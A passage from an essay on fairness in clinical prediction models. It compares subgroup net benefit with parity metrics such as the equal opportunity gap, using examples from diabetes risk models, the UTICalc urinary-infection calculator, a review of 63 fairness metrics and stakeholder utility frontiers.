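R cuts the equal opportunity gap (the difference in true positive rates) from 0.20 to 0.04, but it slightly widens the gap in health, because the extra cases it finds are all in group B, the healthier group. The wider health gap is not a reason to reject R, since group B gains and group A loses almost nothing. But a hospital that used the equal opportunity gap to judge whether R reduces health inequality would wrongly conclude that it does.

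Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to models for type 2 diabetes, using 477,558 volunteers in UK Biobank. A risk above 15% would lead to a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. These were the scores, multiplied by 10,000:

| Group | Nobody treated | Model with ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

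Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the Asian group's score by 32, because the model then underestimated their risk. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap by 25, but through levelling down.

Without a limit on treatment, the hospital can choose the best model for each group, and no group's gain reduces another's benefit. Capacity limits create a trade-off between groups. In a model for lung cancer screening, about 5% of people had a risk above the 1.5% threshold. The researchers then assumed that the health service could scan only 3%, and plotted a frontier of the whole population's net benefit against that of the most deprived fifth. Along this frontier, net benefit varied by at most 0.8 per 10,000 for the whole population, but by 4.2 for the most deprived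 fifth. Giving that group priority would therefore reduce the population's net benefit very little, at least among Biobank volunteers.

### When one unit of benefit is worth more in one group

Net benefit is measured in true positives, but a true positive may be worth more to some people than to others. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in each of which half of the people are sick. Treating a sick person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. The harm of needless treatment differs in the same proportion, so the best threshold is 6.25% in both.

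The model catches 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second. Its net benefit over both groups is slightly higher than that of treating everyone (0.4693 compared with 0.4667), but average quality of life is slightly lower (91.49 compared with 91.50). This happens because the model does worse in the first group than treating everyone would, and better in the second, and the overall net benefit gives too little weight to the first group's loss.

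A hundredth of a point would not matter to any hospital, so the example proves only that a reversal is possible. Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign when net benefit favours the model in one group and an alternative in another. They report that Vickers, a developer of decision curve analysis, prefers to start with the whole population and to require compelling evidence before drawing separate conclusions for groups. His caution makes sense for small groups. But a hospital can see the warning sign only if it calculates net benefit for each group, so it should do this and report how uncertain the results are.

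### UTICalc: a fairer calculator and the same expected outcomes

UTICalc estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Confirming an infection requires a urine sample, which usually means passing a catheter into the bladder. The calculator recommends a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. A second model then adds the urine results and recommends antibiotics if the risk is at least 5%.

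The 2018 version used the child's age, sex and circumcision status, how high the fever was, whether it had another source, and whether the child was Black. In 2022 the developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the change made outcomes fairer as well as predictions.

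They built a decision tree that starts with the choice about the catheter. If a child gets one, the tree branches on the urine result, the choice about antibiotics, whether the child is infected, and whether the infection resists the drug, which they assumed happens 10% of the time. If a child doesn't get one, the tree branches only on whether the child has an infection. Each path ends in a utility based on what a patient or insurer might pay:

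| Path | Cost |
|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 |
| No catheter, infection, second visit | $1,804 |
| Catheter, no infection, no antibiotics | $1,324 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics work | $1,328 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics fail | $2,232 |

The results for the two versions were:

| Measure | 2018, with race | 2022, without race | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
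| Equal opportunity gap | 0.438 | 0.141 | < 0.0001 |
| Expected utility (0 to 1) | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | 0.54 |
| Difference in expected utility between groups | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.44 |

The new version clearly did better on equal opportunity, but neither version did better on expected utility. Even so, the decision changed for 77 of the 292 children. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and seven no longer did. Of 180 other children, eight newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

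Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes, but their evidence is weak. The difference in expected utility fell by 0.008, which is more than half. Given its reported standard deviation of 0.0027, a change that large would normally be statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.44. The bootstrap samples also contained only 100 children each, so the analysis could have missed a real improvement.

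A deeper problem is that the tree calculates expected utility from the calculator's own probabilities, so a version that underestimates the risk for Black children also underestimates the harm of leaving them without a catheter. The researchers repeated the analysis with recalibrated scores and again found no significant change in expected utility, but nobody measured the children's actual outcomes.

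The utilities are also doubtful. At face value, the bills would justify a catheter only above a risk of about 52%, even with a perfect urine test. The researchers therefore applied a quadratic transformation, which gives extra weight to high bills, and tuned it so that the tree's threshold for using a catheter fell at 2%, the cut-off already in use. Giving antibiotics without any test still scored best, so they removed that option. Bills also leave out a child's pain and any lasting kidney damage. The study usefully demonstrates how to connect predictions to outcomes, but it cannot establish that removing race from UTICalc made no difference to patients.

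### An appraisal of 63 fairness metrics

Few fairness metrics even attempt to measure patient benefit. Matos and colleagues found their 63 metrics in 42 papers. Developers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical utility. Of the 63, 48 compare a model's performance between groups, while 15 compare its scores or flags without using the true outcome. The reviewers sorted the metrics into three levels:

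| Metric | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Difference in AUROC | Recommended, together with a calibration metric |
| Flagging rates among patients with the same legitimate risk factors | Recommended, if those factors work alike in every group |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended, if there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Differences in calibration | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
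| Demographic parity | Use with caution |
| Difference in accuracy | Inadvisable |

The last verdict affects claims of FA-dominance because Liang and colleagues' main definition uses this gap. The reviewers object that the gap treats all errors alike and that a flawed model can score better on it than a sound one.

The reviewers also recommend reporting confidence intervals, examining combinations such as race with sex, and checking that a model meets a minimum standard for every group instead of pursuing equality above all else. These recommendations are judgements, not test results, and the reviewers also call for further evaluation of subgroup net benefit. But their main complaint is fair. The field is concerned with harm to patients, yet it has produced hardly any ways to compare that harm, despite producing dozens for comparing error rates.

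### What parity measures can still contribute

The case for net benefit depends on someone knowing the right threshold, because the threshold sets the weight given to a false alarm. Clinicians disagreed widely about the right threshold for ADNEX. A true positive rate requires no such weight, so a hospital's critics can calculate it without accepting the hospital's values. But it still depends on the threshold in use, and treating a gap in true positive rates between groups as the only thing that matters is also a value judgement.

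Calibration is only as good as the recorded outcome. The commercial score that predicted cost was well calibrated but still failed to flag sick Black patients. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that does not use the outcome label might have revealed the problem earlier. Comparing flagging rates by race among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses would have done so, but plain demographic parity would not.

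Calibration can also fail when patients are missing from the data, a problem Pfohl and colleagues considered in their later study of ideal models. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends on both outcome and group, a model can be perfectly calibrated for each group in the data but miscalibrated by different amounts across groups among the patients it will serve. No test on the data alone can detect this, so a hospital has to know how patients came to be in its records.

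A model can also be well calibrated but useless. If a hospital gave everyone in a group the group's average risk, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones within the group. In the example with equal prevalence, the gap between true positive rates of 90% and 55% is a warning that the hospital knows too little about group B. Overall net benefit would not show this problem.

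Hoche and colleagues distinguish model fairness (similar performance across groups) from outcome fairness (similar health across groups). Staff can weaken the link between the two by trusting a model too much or by ignoring it. If they trust it too much, the patients for whom it is least accurate suffer most, so a performance gap can matter even when the intended decisions look harmless. Good outcomes do not prove that the model is fair, because staff may be compensating for its mistakes.

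These are good reasons to measure and investigate gaps, but weaker reasons to force a gap to zero, because changing the thresholds doesn't correct a bad label or supply missing information. As an intermediate check, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting one group so that its patients resemble the other group's, then comparing performance again. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients explains it. If it remains among patients with the same scores, the model is probably misjudging risk in at least one group.

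### Plotting the utilities of several stakeholders

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the two-axis plot but changing what it measures. One axis shows the decision maker's utility, such as a bank's profit. The other shows the utility of a "social planner", which depends on how well the decisions serve the people they affect. The planner can be egalitarian or Rawlsian, as in Liang and colleagues' framework, but compares the groups' average utilities instead of their error rates.

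Gupta and colleagues open with an example that uses German credit records, which Cruz and Hardt had rejected as a benchmark. They found the lending rules on the frontier of accuracy and equal opportunity, then plotted the same rules by utility. Those rules covered a small part of the new plot, and other rules often did better. With separate thresholds for each group, the bank could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all inequality for the egalitarian planner left the bank with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues therefore want everyone involved to see the whole frontier before anyone fixes a fairness constraint.

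The approach suits medicine, where a hospital and its patients often value a false alarm differently, but it makes the choice of utilities even more important. Suppose the invented hospital pays for every follow-up test and so counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed case, while its patients use the 10% threshold. The hospital prefers P to R. A Rawlsian planner who measures what each group gains from the classifier sees group B as the worse-off group. Group B's net benefit is 0.050 under P and 0.062 under R, so the planner prefers R. Because the hospital and the planner disagree, neither classifier dominates on that plot.

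If the planner instead measures each group's health after treatment, group A is worse off because it has twice as much disease. P then does slightly better than R, since R raises four more false alarms in group A and finds no more of its cases. P now dominates R only because the planner changed the definition of who is worst off.
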